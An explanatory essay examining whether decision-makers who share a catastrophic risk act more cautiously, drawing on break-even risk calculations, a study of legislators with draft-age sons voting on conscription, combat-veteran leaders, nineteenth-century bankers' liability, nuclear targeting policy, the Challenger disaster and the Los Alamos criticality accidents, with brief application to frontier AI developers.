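# Whether Personal Exposure to Catastrophic Risk Makes Decision-Makers More Cautious

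## What personal exposure is and how it could change a decision

Personal exposure is the harm a decision-maker would suffer if the risk they are deciding about came true. An airline pilot has a lot, because a crash that kills the passengers will usually kill the pilot too. A fund manager who loses clients' savings but keeps last year's bonus has very little. People often assume that anyone who shares the danger will be careful, and they apply this assumption to presidents who would die in a nuclear war they started and, more recently, to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Some people who warn that AI could cause human extinction work at those companies or used to, a situation with few precedents according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*. Opinions differ on whether sharing the danger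 makes people more careful, changes little, or pushes them to take bigger risks.

Economists approach the question through the opposite case, in which the danger falls on someone else. An externality is a cost that a decision puts on people who had no say in it. Decision-makers internalise a cost when they bear it themselves and so take it into account. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else would bear the loss. The best-known remedy is to make the decision-maker share the loss. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue for this as a moral rule that anyone whose action might harm others should risk some damage too. They take as their example the Babylonian code of Hammurabi, under which a builder was to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. They also want helicopter mechanics to take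 random flights on the helicopters they maintain.

Taleb and Sandis say exposure has two effects. It gives people a reason to be careful, and it removes reckless people, as when reckless drivers eventually crash and stop endangering everyone else. The second effect helps only if careful people are still there after the reckless are gone. In a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms every party including those who held back, the careful are harmed too, so only the incentive can help. Taleb and Sandis call exposure necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies can take more risk because of that stake.

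### Kinds of exposure

The simplest kind of personal exposure is the risk of one's own death in the near future. A technician handling explosives faces this risk and can usually escape it by putting the explosives down. But when a catastrophe would kill everyone, one person's restraint may not remove the danger, because a rival may go ahead anyway.

Loss of office or liberty matters most to political leaders. Some risk forcible removal from power through a coup, revolt or invasion, usually followed by exile, prison or death. Leaders can face this for retreating as well as for fighting and losing, so the cautious choice can also expose them to personal risk.

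Danger to their children can influence people who are no longer much moved by danger to themselves. A politician of seventy-five will not be conscripted, which is presumably why the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose proposal Taleb and Sandis endorse, wanted those who vote for war to subject themselves or their kin to the draft. Risking one's fortune is a milder form of exposure, since nobody can lose more than they own and the risk usually comes with a matching chance of gain. Taleb and Sandis still count it as exposure, along with risk to one's reputation. They follow the Talmudic reading of "eye for eye", on which a penalty need not match the injury in kind as long as it is severe enough to deter.

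One person can have several kinds of personal exposure at once, and they may favor different decisions. The head of a frontier AI developer might expect to die with everyone else if a system went badly wrong, but also to lose a fortune and a position by declining to build it.

### What counts as more cautious

"More cautious" has to mean something an observer could check. Here it means choosing a slower or safer course, not acting at all, or insisting on a lower probability of disaster before going ahead.

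One episode in biology shows most of the forms this caution can take. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to bacterial DNA and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. He stopped after colleagues worried that it could escape from the laboratory. In 1974 a committee he led asked for a moratorium on certain experiments of this type, and biologists observed it although some disagreed. The next year, a conference at Asilomar let most of the work resume under strict guidelines and ruled out the most dangerous experiments. Within three years, biologists had refused some experiments, delayed others and added safeguards. Berg said in 2007, as AI Impacts reports, that they had overestimated the risks but had no data to go on. Caution can be sensible on the evidence at the time and still prove unnecessary.

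It is harder to observe whether decision-makers will accept only a lower probability of disaster, because they have to state a number. Some industries do state one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to estimate the risk, compare it with a limit fixed beforehand, add safety measures if the estimate is too high, and repeat. In American aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. When the paper was written, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this sort, and defined their thresholds by what a model could do. Koessler and colleagues think a stated limit guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, but warn that it gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

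A limit on acceptable risk is of little use if nobody can estimate the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Compton told her he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if calculation had put the chance of destroying the earth above about three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for the calculation and found that the physicists' analysis contained no probability, only strong arguments that the explosion could not spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who had headed the project's theoretical division, suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Because Compton never corrected Buck, Kent still infers that Compton considered a risk of about that size the most he could accept.

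A decision-maker who holds back may do so because they expect little benefit from going ahead, not because they are personally exposed to the risk. A fair test compares decisions that differ only in what the decision-maker personally stands to lose, and such pairs are rare in history.

### The break-even risk

Suppose a decision-maker can go ahead with something that will either succeed or end in catastrophe, or can hold back. Let W be the value to them if all goes well, R the value of holding back, and D the value of catastrophe, with W the highest of the three and D the lowest. If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, going ahead is worth $(1-p)W + pD$ on average. Holding back is worth R for certain. The two are equally good when

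$$(1-p)W + pD = R$$

and solving for $p$ gives the break-even risk:

$$p^* = \frac{W-R}{W-D}$$

The numerator is how much better success would be than holding back, and the denominator is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A decision-maker who follows this rule goes ahead if they believe the probability of catastrophe is below $p^*$ and holds back if they believe it is above.

| Case | W | R | D | Break-even risk |
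|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Catastrophe is worse, because they also care about others | 100 | 80 | −300 | 5% |
| Holding back is worse | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| Both at once | 100 | 30 | −300 | 17.5% |

In the last case, the decision-maker dreads catastrophe far more than at the starting point but will accept nearly the same risk, because declining it has become so unattractive. Predicting what someone will do therefore requires knowing both whether they would suffer in a disaster and what happens to them if they decline the risk.

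The numbers measure how much the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another. Only their relative spacing matters, so doubling all three or adding fifty to each leaves $p^*$ unchanged. They are not sums of money, and the distinction has a large effect on $p^*$. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He uses the same formula with death set at zero, so that $p^* = 1 - R/W$, and supposes that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. If satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption, the break-even risk is 35%. If extra consumption loses its value faster, as economists often assume, the break-even risk falls to 4.9% or 1.9%, depending on how much faster. Longer lives in the good outcome raise these figures. His model also implies that rich people should be less willing to gamble than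 poor people, since they already have most of the benefits money can bring. For the founder of an AI company, this suggests a high R and a low break-even risk, unless the founder wants something other than consumption, such as being first.

The break-even risk is easy to confuse with the probability itself. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had written that he might accept a probability of existential catastrophe as high as 0.02 in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter", and some readers took it as his forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that he had meant the risk he would accept. He then forecast a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and favoured proceeding with extreme caution. Although his two figures are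 the same, one is the risk he would accept and the other is the risk he expected, and personal exposure could affect either.

We can state the three views in these terms. On the view that sharing the danger makes people careful, exposure lowers D and so lowers $p^*$. On the view that it changes little, exposure fails to protect because people misjudge the probability, so someone with a break-even risk of 5% will still accept a 10% danger that they believe is 1%. On the view that it can make people gamble, exposure comes with a low R and so raises $p^*$.

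### One life and all lives

Even if exposure works as its defenders hope, it makes decision-makers cautious only on their own behalf. With a 10% risk of human extinction, a decision-maker's own expected loss is a tenth of one life, while the expected loss for a world of eight billion people is about 800 million lives. A person could weigh their own loss with perfect care and still leave almost all of the total out of the decision.

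The gap is widest where the probability is small. AI Impacts points out that Compton's three in a million is about the chance of dying in a single skydive, which plenty of people accept for fun. Applied to the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent raises the same objection to a safety assessment of a particle collider on Long Island. Before it opened, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the earth over ten years was below two in a hundred million, and they described that as safe. They were exposed to the risk themselves, but for any one of them it was trivial. Kent calculates that their bound allowed for up to 120 expected deaths. The bound was an upper limit, not an estimate, and other arguments suggested that the true risk was nil, but he doubts that anyone would have let the experiment proceed had it been certain to kill 120 people.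 He objects to leaving such decisions to the "personal risk criteria" of the scientists whom a laboratory happens to consult.

Safety regulators already distinguish between the two standards. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites, separates individual risk from societal risk. Individual risk is a particular person's chance of death, while societal risk relates the frequency of an accident to the number of people it would affect. Living beside a plant gives its manager a strong reason to care about the individual risk, but no further reason to care whether the town has a hundred people in it or a hundred thousand.

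Strictly speaking, a decision-maker who would die in a shared catastrophe faces no moral hazard over their own life, since nobody else can bear that loss for them. Their decisions still put everyone else's lives at risk, and this externality also affects how much people will spend on prevention. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Jason Matheny's description of extinction risks as "market failures", in which an individual gets no perceptible benefit from paying to reduce them.

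Self-interest alone would give the right answer under one condition, that everyone shares equally in both the growth and the danger. Jones's model assumes this, so the size of the population cancels out and a risk worth taking for one person is worth taking for all. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *chad jones paper modeling ai and x risk vs growth* called the assumption of equal gains "laughably naïve". The objection has force, because people who gain different amounts will accept different levels of risk. Suppose the developer's values are 100, 80 and 0 as before, and a bystander's are 84, 80 and 0 because success would improve the bystander's life only slightly. The developer breaks even at a 20% risk and the bystander at just under 5%. At a 10% risk, a fully exposed and entirely rational developer would take a gamble that the bystander would refuse.

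A little concern for other people can close that gap. The D of −300 in the table fits someone who counts the deaths of all other people together as three times as bad as their own, and who expects those people to gain nothing from success. Spread over eight billion people, that gives each death less than one two-billionth of the weight they give their own. If they expected everyone else to gain as much as they would, and cared about those gains as well as the deaths, their break-even risk would return to 20%. Altruism lowers the break-even risk only when other people have less to gain, or more to lose, than the person deciding.

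Jones points out that an individual faces the same 10% chance of death whether 10% of the population is certain to die or there is a 10% chance that everyone will. A planner who only adds up individual interests would treat the two cases alike. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that this instinct, which the sums above leave out, could justify a stricter limit. According to Kent, consistency with existing policy on radiation hazards would require a catastrophe risk of no more than about one in a quadrillion per year, even if future generations are given no value. He thinks there is a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude lower if they are counted.

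## The view that people who share the danger take more care

People who hold this view blame much of the recklessness in war and banking on moral hazard, and think decision-makers would be more cautious if they suffered the consequences themselves. Immanuel Kant made the classic argument for it in his 1795 essay on perpetual peace. He thought citizens would hesitate to consent to a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. He argued that a ruler who treats the state as his property can go to war for trivial reasons because he gives up none of his banquets, hunts or palaces.

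Economists reached a similar idea by asking why wars happen. War is destructive, so two governments could in principle agree on a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. In 2007 Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli showed that if the person who decides gets a larger share of the gains from war than of its costs, a country may fight even when the two sides could make binding payments to each other to avoid it.

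The formula for the break-even risk shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a ruler values victory at 100 and peace at 80. If he would keep most of his comforts after a defeat, so that defeat is worth 70 to him, his break-even risk is 20/30, and he will accept up to a two-in-three chance of losing. If defeat would cost him everything and is worth 0, he will accept at most a one-in-five chance. The argument appeals to people who distrust rulers because it applies even to selfish ones and doesn't require them to become kinder or wiser.

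### Legislators with sons of draft age

This view is hard to test on real politicians. A senator who takes money from an arms manufacturer and then votes for war may have been swayed by the money, or the manufacturer may have backed him because he already favored war. A good test needs politicians whose personal stakes differ for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, used the sex of legislators' children to compare members of Congress with different personal stakes in conscription. The United States drafted only men for the two World Wars, Korea and Vietnam, so a member with a twenty-two-year-old son stood to lose more from a vote for conscription than a colleague with a daughter of the same age. Whether the child was a boy or a girl was a matter of chance.

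McGuirk and colleagues found 248 roll-call votes on conscription between 1917 and 1974. They read newspaper reports from the time to work out which side favored the draft, and these sometimes reversed their first guess. For example, isolationists supported a 1917 Senate amendment that appears to favor the draft, since it would have let the president conscript 500,000 men if too few volunteered within ninety days. They supported it because the original bill provided for a draft without calling for volunteers first. The researchers could classify 140 of the votes. They then used census records, obituaries and biographies to identify 5,737 children of the 2,287 legislators who cast them.

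They treat a legislator's vote as a compromise between four influences:

$$V = a_1 M + a_2 Q + a_3 F + \theta S$$

Here M is the position the typical voter in the district wants, Q is the national party's position, F is the legislator's own ideology, and S is the position that best suits the legislator's private interests. Each runs from 0 (against conscription) to 1 (for it), and the four weights add up to one. Earlier research on Congress usually left out S, which amounts to assuming that its weight, θ, is zero. Having a son of draft age lowers S and should not affect M, Q or F. If legislators with such sons vote against conscription more often, θ must be greater than zero.

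Members with at least one draft-age son supported conscription in 56% of votes, compared with 63% for members with draft-age daughters but no draft-age sons. Among legislators with the same number of children and the same number of sons, the gap widened to 11 percentage points. Within the same vote, it was 7 or 8 points. These gaps are between an eighth and a fifth of average support, which was 58%. Members of the president's party were 11 points more likely to support conscription than other members, a difference of about the same size.

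Holding the number of sons constant matters because daughters can change a parent's politics. The economist Ebonya Washington found that legislators with more daughters vote more liberally. McGuirk and colleagues could separate this effect from the effect of having sons of draft age, because a legislator with two sons may have both, one or neither of them in that age range on the day of a vote.

The upper age limit for the draft, which ranged from 25 to 45 depending on the bill, provides another test. Among legislators with exactly one son, those whose son was just too old to be drafted were about 19 points more likely to support conscription than those whose son was just young enough. The same comparison for legislators with only one daughter shows no jump. The 19-point difference may be larger than the son-daughter gap because some daughters had husbands who could be drafted, so their parents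 were partly exposed too. Among 711 legislators followed over time as their children entered or left the draft ages, support was 6 to 11 points lower when they had a draft-age son. Fixed differences between people, such as a pacifist temperament or an unusual district, cannot explain that result.

That leaves two ways in which a son could have changed the vote. The danger might have made his father care more about the burden of the draft, or it might have led the father to learn how heavy that burden was for everybody. A father who had learned this should keep opposing conscription once his own son is safe, but support recovered quickly. One year after a legislator's youngest son passed the upper age limit, the legislator was about 12 points more likely to vote for conscription than one year before, relative to legislators whose daughters passed the same age. That estimate is only marginally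 significant. The estimate for three years after is of similar size and somewhat firmer, and later ones are smaller but still positive. This is good evidence that the votes changed because of personal exposure, not because of what fathers had learned about the draft.

The danger that produced these effects was not very large. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that 1.2% of those who served in this period died, and that a man who registered for the draft had about a 0.2% chance of being killed in battle. Families also faced injuries, lost earnings and the trouble of getting a son out of service. Some legislators did lose sons, including Edward Pou of North Carolina, whose son died in France in the First World War, and John Murdock of Arizona, whose son died in 1943.

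The study is probably the best evidence for the view, but it covers only danger to a child and votes on conscription. Parents may fear danger to a child more than danger to themselves, in which case a legislator's own exposure would have a smaller effect. The data don't show whether this is so. A legislator could also oppose conscription to protect a son while still supporting a war. On votes unrelated to the draft, legislators with draft-age sons sided with the well-known hawks as often as other legislators did. There is no sign that their caution extended beyond the measure that threatened their sons.

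If a hundred legislators acquired draft-age sons, most would vote as before, but between seven and eleven would change sides on a typical vote, which can be enough to change the outcome. The researchers calculate that 30 of the 88 votes in which a majority favored conscription would have gone the other way if every member had had a draft-age son. These include votes on a 1970 attempt in the Senate to end the draft and a 1971 attempt to withdraw from southeast Asia. The calculation assumes that the effect per legislator would stay the same if all of them had draft-age sons, and that party leaders would not have rewritten bills they expected to lose.

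More caution is not always better. In August 1941, four months before Pearl Harbor, the House voted 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in service for another eighteen months. If one more member had had a draft-age son, the extension might have failed. During the First World War, the draft was popular, and legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to be reelected. McGuirk and colleagues model a son at risk as a private interest that can pull a politician away from what voters want, much as a bribe would. Their data bear out their conclusion that elites who do not bear the costs of conflict are more likely to support it, but do not show which group of legislators judged the costs to the country correctly.

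### Leaders who have seen combat

Voters often suppose that a leader who has been in combat will be more reluctant to send others into it. John Kerry ran for president in 2004 partly on that argument, as a decorated Vietnam veteran facing a president who had served in the National Guard without seeing combat. Some scholars held that military service teaches people to see force as a solution, while others, following Samuel Huntington, held that officers are more reluctant than civilians to start wars because they know what wars are like.

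Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, theorized that military service makes leaders comfortable with using force, but that combat also teaches them its horrors, which cancels this out. If so, the most dangerous leaders should be those who served but never fought, such as Kaiser Wilhelm II. They collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and counted a leader as having seen combat if he had been deployed where the enemy might have killed him. They then looked at which leaders started militarized disputes, meaning that their country made a military challenge to another.

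The table gives figures from their 2012 draft. The first column is the raw share of years in office in which leaders started a dispute. The second is the yearly probability their statistical model predicts after adjusting for the country's power, its type of government, the leader's age and whether anyone had recently challenged the country.

| Leader's background | Raw share | Predicted probability |
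|---|---|---|
| No military service | 14% | 12% |
| Combat | 22% | 13% |
| Service without combat | 24% | 18% |
| Former rebel | 22% | 17% |

In the raw figures, leaders who had never served started the fewest disputes, which doesn't fit the view that "chicken hawks" with no military experience are to blame for wars. After the adjustments, combat veterans look about the same as leaders who never served, but leaders who served without fighting still look more likely to start disputes. In the draft, Horowitz and Stam estimate the increase in risk at 55% for service without combat and 58% for a rebel background.

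Even on Horowitz and Stam's own reading, combat at most cancels the effect of military service, leaving leaders no more careful than civilians. Former rebels fit the view even less well. A rebel usually faces prison or death if he loses, so he has lived with more personal danger than most soldiers, yet former rebels started more disputes. Horowitz and Stam suggest that people who join rebellions are unusually tolerant of risk, and that those who go on to govern have usually learned that force works. Combat experience was also associated with more disputes in strongly autocratic states and under military governments.

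All of these comparisons have the problem that military experience, unlike the sex of a child, is not assigned at random. Bold people may volunteer more often, commanders may not choose at random whom they send to the front, and a country that expects trouble may pick a leader with a military record.

Horowitz and Stam tried several ways around this. They looked at leaders who took over by the normal rules after a predecessor died of natural causes, since nobody chose the date of the change and voters had paid less attention to the successor's record. They separately examined countries that had not been in a dispute for five years, which have little reason to choose a warlike leader. They also predicted who would have served from facts such as whether the country had conscription when the leader was young. In the first two tests, leaders who had served without fighting were more likely to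 start disputes than leaders who had never served. In the third, which did not separate leaders who had fought from those who had only served, leaders with any military service were more likely to start disputes.

These tests give weaker support to the claim that combat restrains people. In the countries with no recent disputes, combat veterans were also clearly more likely than leaders with no service to start one. The model's estimates are 0.75 for veterans without combat experience and 0.67 for those with it, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.5 in either direction. The difference is therefore much too small to count as evidence of restraint. Horowitz and Stam think that in a peaceful country any leader with a military background makes some disputes more likely. If so, the restraining effect of combat depends on which countries one looks at.

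A more basic problem with using this study to support the view is that a head of state who fought at twenty will not be sent to the front at sixty. He remembers danger and may judge the harm war does better because of it, as Khrushchev claimed to when he told Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis that he had been through two wars. But his personal exposure to the next war is the same as that of a colleague who served behind a desk. The legislators in the conscription study lost their caution within a year or so of the danger passing, which suggests that remembering an old risk may not make people as cautious as facing a present one.

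Surveys on the effects of combat also show mixed results. Retired American officers who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk than those who had not, but they approved of using force in fewer situations. Villagers in Burundi who had lived through fighting became more willing to take risks and more altruistic.

### Bankers and their own money

Financial ruin is less serious than death, but researchers can measure it, and bankers face it often enough to allow comparison. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers in nineteenth-century New England who did the same job but stood to lose different amounts. Under the old rules of marriage, a wife's property passed largely into her husband's control, and his creditors could take it if he failed. During the century, the states passed laws that let married women keep their property separate, but these generally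 applied only to couples who married afterwards. Two bank presidents in one town could therefore run similar banks under the same regulations, but only the one who had married before the law could lose his wife's inheritance along with his own fortune.

Bankers with more protection took more risks. From 1867 to 1880, banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. In the long depression that began in 1873, they lost more capital and more deposits. The effects were strongest among bankers whose liability the law had reduced most.

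That last result matters because the date of a wedding is not as random as the sex of a child. Men who married after the law were probably younger on average than men who married before it, and younger men might run riskier banks anyway. But age alone would not explain why the difference was largest where the wife had the most property protected from creditors. The finding strongly supports the view in a setting where decision-makers bore the danger themselves and only the downside had changed.

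Caution among bankers could do harm if it kept money from good projects. According to a Cato Institute account of the study, the researchers checked for this using about 1,000 firms in the 1870 census of manufacturers. Steam power was then a new technology that needed a lot of money up front. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use steam, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents had married before or after a law that changed their personal exposure. The more exposed bankers seem to have avoided bad risks without refusing useful ones, although steam engines are only one kind of investment. Waikar (2018), writing for Stanford's business school, connected the result to the modern debate over bank regulation and reported that banks do better when managers are liable for bad investments.

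Evidence from the 2008 financial crisis does not support this view. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found no evidence that American banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price, and some evidence that those banks did worse. The median chief executive went into the crisis with shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times his total pay for 2006. The chief executives did not sell ahead of the crash, and they lost very large sums.

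The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because owning shares exposes a banker to risk differently from being liable for debts. Suppose a bank president values a successful gamble at 100, a safe loan at 80 and failure at 0. He would gamble if the chance of failure were below 20%. If creditors could also take his wife's property, failure might be worth −100 to him, and the threshold would fall to 10%. If he instead owned five times as many shares, success would be worth 500, the safe loan 400 and failure still 0, so the threshold would stay at 20%. A larger shareholding multiplies his gains along with his losses, and it makes him more careful only to the extent that he values each extra dollar less as he gets richer. Shareholders can also lose no more than they invested, and depositors, lenders and the public bear any further losses. A chief executive whose interests match the shareholders'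 therefore has some reason to take risks at the expense of these other groups.

A poor result in a crisis also does not prove that a bank knowingly took reckless risks. The chiefs held on to their shares, which suggests that they did not see the crash coming. If so, their exposure gave them little reason to be careful, because they thought a disaster very unlikely. The New England bankers may have been better able to judge their risks, since a loan to a local merchant is easier to assess than a portfolio of mortgage securities.

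Rules that make people share losses are therefore more promising than rules that give them a stake that can rise or fall. Hammurabi's code made builders share losses but gave them no bonus for houses that stood.

### Threatening the leaders themselves

American nuclear strategists applied the same reasoning to an enemy. During the 1970s some of them doubted that threatening Soviet cities was enough to deter a government that had itself killed millions of its citizens. They argued that if Soviet leaders cared mainly about their own survival and power, the United States should threaten those. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, argued that the Soviet leadership valued the regime's survival and its instruments of control at least as highly as the lives of the general population, short of an all-out nuclear war.

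Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980. It was secret, but its outlines soon reached the newspapers, and most of it has since been declassified. The directive requires American forces to be able to fight so that an enemy would not achieve his war aims and would suffer losses that were unacceptable, or at least greater than his gains. It calls for the ability to aim most of a first response at military and control targets, and for ready plans to attack the Soviet system of political control. The reasoning about how an individual member of the Politburo would feel about dying comes from officials such as Brown, who explained the policy in public, rather than from the directive itself.

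Nobody has shown that the directive made Soviet leaders more cautious. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States after 1980, but it had not done so before, and Brown presented the directive as a refinement of existing policy. The directive may also have added little to Soviet leaders' personal danger, because a leader who started a nuclear war before 1980 already had good reason to expect that he would lose his country and quite possibly his life.

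Critics thought the threat could backfire. A war is harder to stop if nobody left on the other side has the authority to end it. Leaders who fear a sudden strike on themselves may also want to fire first, or let subordinates fire without them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if a surprise attack had killed the leadership. Fear of such an attack was one reason for it, although there is no good evidence that the directive in particular was the cause. Unlike a congressman with a son of draft age, a government under this kind of threat can respond by changing its weapons and chain of command, which may increase the danger for everyone.

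## The view that sharing the danger changes little: Los Alamos, Baikonur and the Titan submersible

Someone can want very much to stay alive and still walk into danger because they think the risk is small. People who hold this view say that we grow used to a risk that has not hurt us yet, trust our own skill and give way to deadlines. They claim that people misjudge the probability of disaster, and that having more to lose does little to correct the mistake.

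In the earlier example, making catastrophe worse lowered the break-even risk from 20% to 5%. That changes the decision only of people who estimate the danger at between 5% and 20%. Someone who has badly underestimated it may put it below 5%, and would go ahead either way.

### How a danger becomes normal

The main theory of how people come to underestimate a familiar danger comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up seventy-three seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping between the segments of its booster rockets. In the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying at any temperature below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and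 the shuttle launched at 36°F.

Vaughan expected to find misconduct, because the official investigation had given her a picture of "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When she read the documents behind it, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and had followed it. The engineers could not observe the seals in flight, so they examined the hardware afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and made a repair, at one point adding a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to treat the problem with the seals as an acceptable risk.

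In a 1996 book, Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. An organization departs from its own safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. Geraghty writes in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* that every skipped checklist makes the next one easier to skip because it was fine last time. Nobody has to intend harm or even feel that they are taking a chance. In a passage in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan wrote that engineers and managers had together reached an understanding that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". Before her book, social scientists had mostly explained the launch as groupthink, in which members of a close group suppress their doubts to keep the peace. An article in Astronomy notes that NASA was overconfident because it had never lost anyone in flight, so past success was part of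 that explanation too.

Some of this is reasonable, because a run of successes is evidence of safety. Suppose someone initially thinks a procedure is equally likely to kill one time in twenty or one time in a thousand. After forty trials without harm, they should put the chance of the higher rate at about 12%, down from 50%. But if the procedure does kill one time in twenty, about thirteen people in a hundred will survive forty trials, and each of them will have good grounds for thinking it safe. People therefore learn less from a danger that kills than from one that injures, because nobody still doing the work has experienced the failure.

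A good record is also weak evidence about conditions it doesn't include. Twenty-four shuttle missions had returned safely before Challenger's last flight, but none had launched in such cold weather. Engineers had also found damage to the seals after earlier flights. This was a warning, but it was easy to mistake for proof that the shuttle could tolerate damage. A company that had released many AI systems without disaster could make the same mistake.

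However, Challenger is a poor test of the effect of personal exposure, because the managers who approved the launch were not on board. Vaughan's theory explains how they could misjudge the danger, but it might not apply to people who would have died themselves, since they would have had a much stronger reason to re-examine the evidence. Testing that requires accidents in which the decision-makers were also in danger.

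### Los Alamos, 1945 and 1946

The physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs, needed to know how much plutonium or uranium would sustain a chain reaction. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei or escape through the surface of the metal. If each split causes exactly one more on average, the reaction continues at a steady rate and the assembly is "critical". The reaction dies out if each split causes fewer than one more, and grows if each causes more than one. Some materials reflect escaping neutrons back into the metal, so surrounding a ball of plutonium with such a material can make it critical even if the ball is safe on its own.

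The experimenters built up such a reflector by hand, a piece at a time, while a counter registered the neutrons. The count rose as the assembly came closer to critical, and they tried to stop just short. The physicists called this work "tickling the dragon's tail". They had a small margin for error because a few of the neutrons, well under one in a hundred, emerge some time after the nucleus splits. As long as the reaction needs these late neutrons to keep growing, it grows slowly enough for a person to take the pieces apart. With slightly more reflector, the reaction becomes prompt critical, meaning it no longer needs the late neutrons, and it multiplies far too quickly for anyone to respond.

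The scientists at Los Alamos had warnings. The physicist Robert Wilson was helping a colleague stack cubes of uranium hydride on a wooden table when he noticed that their only neutron counter was not working. When they got it working, it lit up at once, and Wilson thought that adding a few more cubes could have been lethal. He complained furiously to the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, but had to leave the next day for the site of the first bomb test and did not pursue the matter. In June 1945 another assembly of uranium cubes, this one in water, went out of control, but no one was killed.

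On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. As he held the last brick over the pile, the counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He drew back his hand, and the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the pile. Daghlian pushed it off and took the rest apart, but he had already received about 510 rem of radiation. A single dose of 400 to 500 rem kills roughly half of the people who get no treatment. He died less than a month later. An Army guard in the building, who had no part in the experiment, received about 50 rem.

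Daghlian read the counters correctly and tried to respond properly, but his method required him to hold a heavy brick over the core, and a slip was enough to kill him. Fear of death may well have made him watch the counters closely. It could have saved him only if it had led someone to redesign the experiment beforehand, when the danger was easier to ignore.

Nine months later to the day, on 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. (The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* mistakenly gives the interval as three months.) This time the reflector was two hollow beryllium halves that fitted around the plutonium. Spacers were meant to keep the halves from closing, but Slotin preferred to remove them and hold the gap open with a screwdriver. One edge of the upper half touched the lower half, the opposite edge rested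 on the tip of the screwdriver, and his left thumb was in a hole at the top. The screwdriver slipped and the halves closed. Slotin knocked them apart, probably in less than half a second, but he had received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later, aged thirty-five.

Few people could have understood the danger better than Slotin, who had helped assemble the core of the first nuclear device and was perhaps the world's leading expert on handling dangerous quantities of plutonium. He knew how Daghlian had died. According to APS News' *May 21, 1946* (2014), Enrico Fermi, who had led the building of the first reactor, told him he would be "dead within a year" if he kept ignoring the safety rules.

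Deadline pressure explains little in Slotin's case. The war had been over for months, and although the laboratory planned to use the core in a test that summer, nothing seems to have depended on doing this demonstration without spacers. The New Yorker blames the laboratory's wartime habit of putting speed ahead of safety. One purpose of the experiment was to train a successor so that Slotin could return to research in biology.

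Slotin would have lost almost nothing by keeping the spacers in. If success was worth 100 to him, keeping them in was worth 99.9 and death was worth 0, then removing them made sense only if his chance of dying was below one in a thousand. Unless he valued working without them much more than that, he must have thought his chance of a fatal slip was tiny. He may have enjoyed the danger. APS News describes him as something of a daredevil who told stories of fighting in the Spanish Civil War, although his brother said he had only been on a walking tour of Spain. Dangerous work can attract people who like danger, and being exposed to it will restrain them less than it would others.

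Slotin's seven companions received doses of roughly 360, 250, 160, 110, 65, 47 and 37 rem. These can only be estimates, since APS News reports that none of them was wearing a radiation badge. Although they shared the danger, several who might have objected to the screwdriver stood and watched. They may have relied on Slotin's judgment, as he did.

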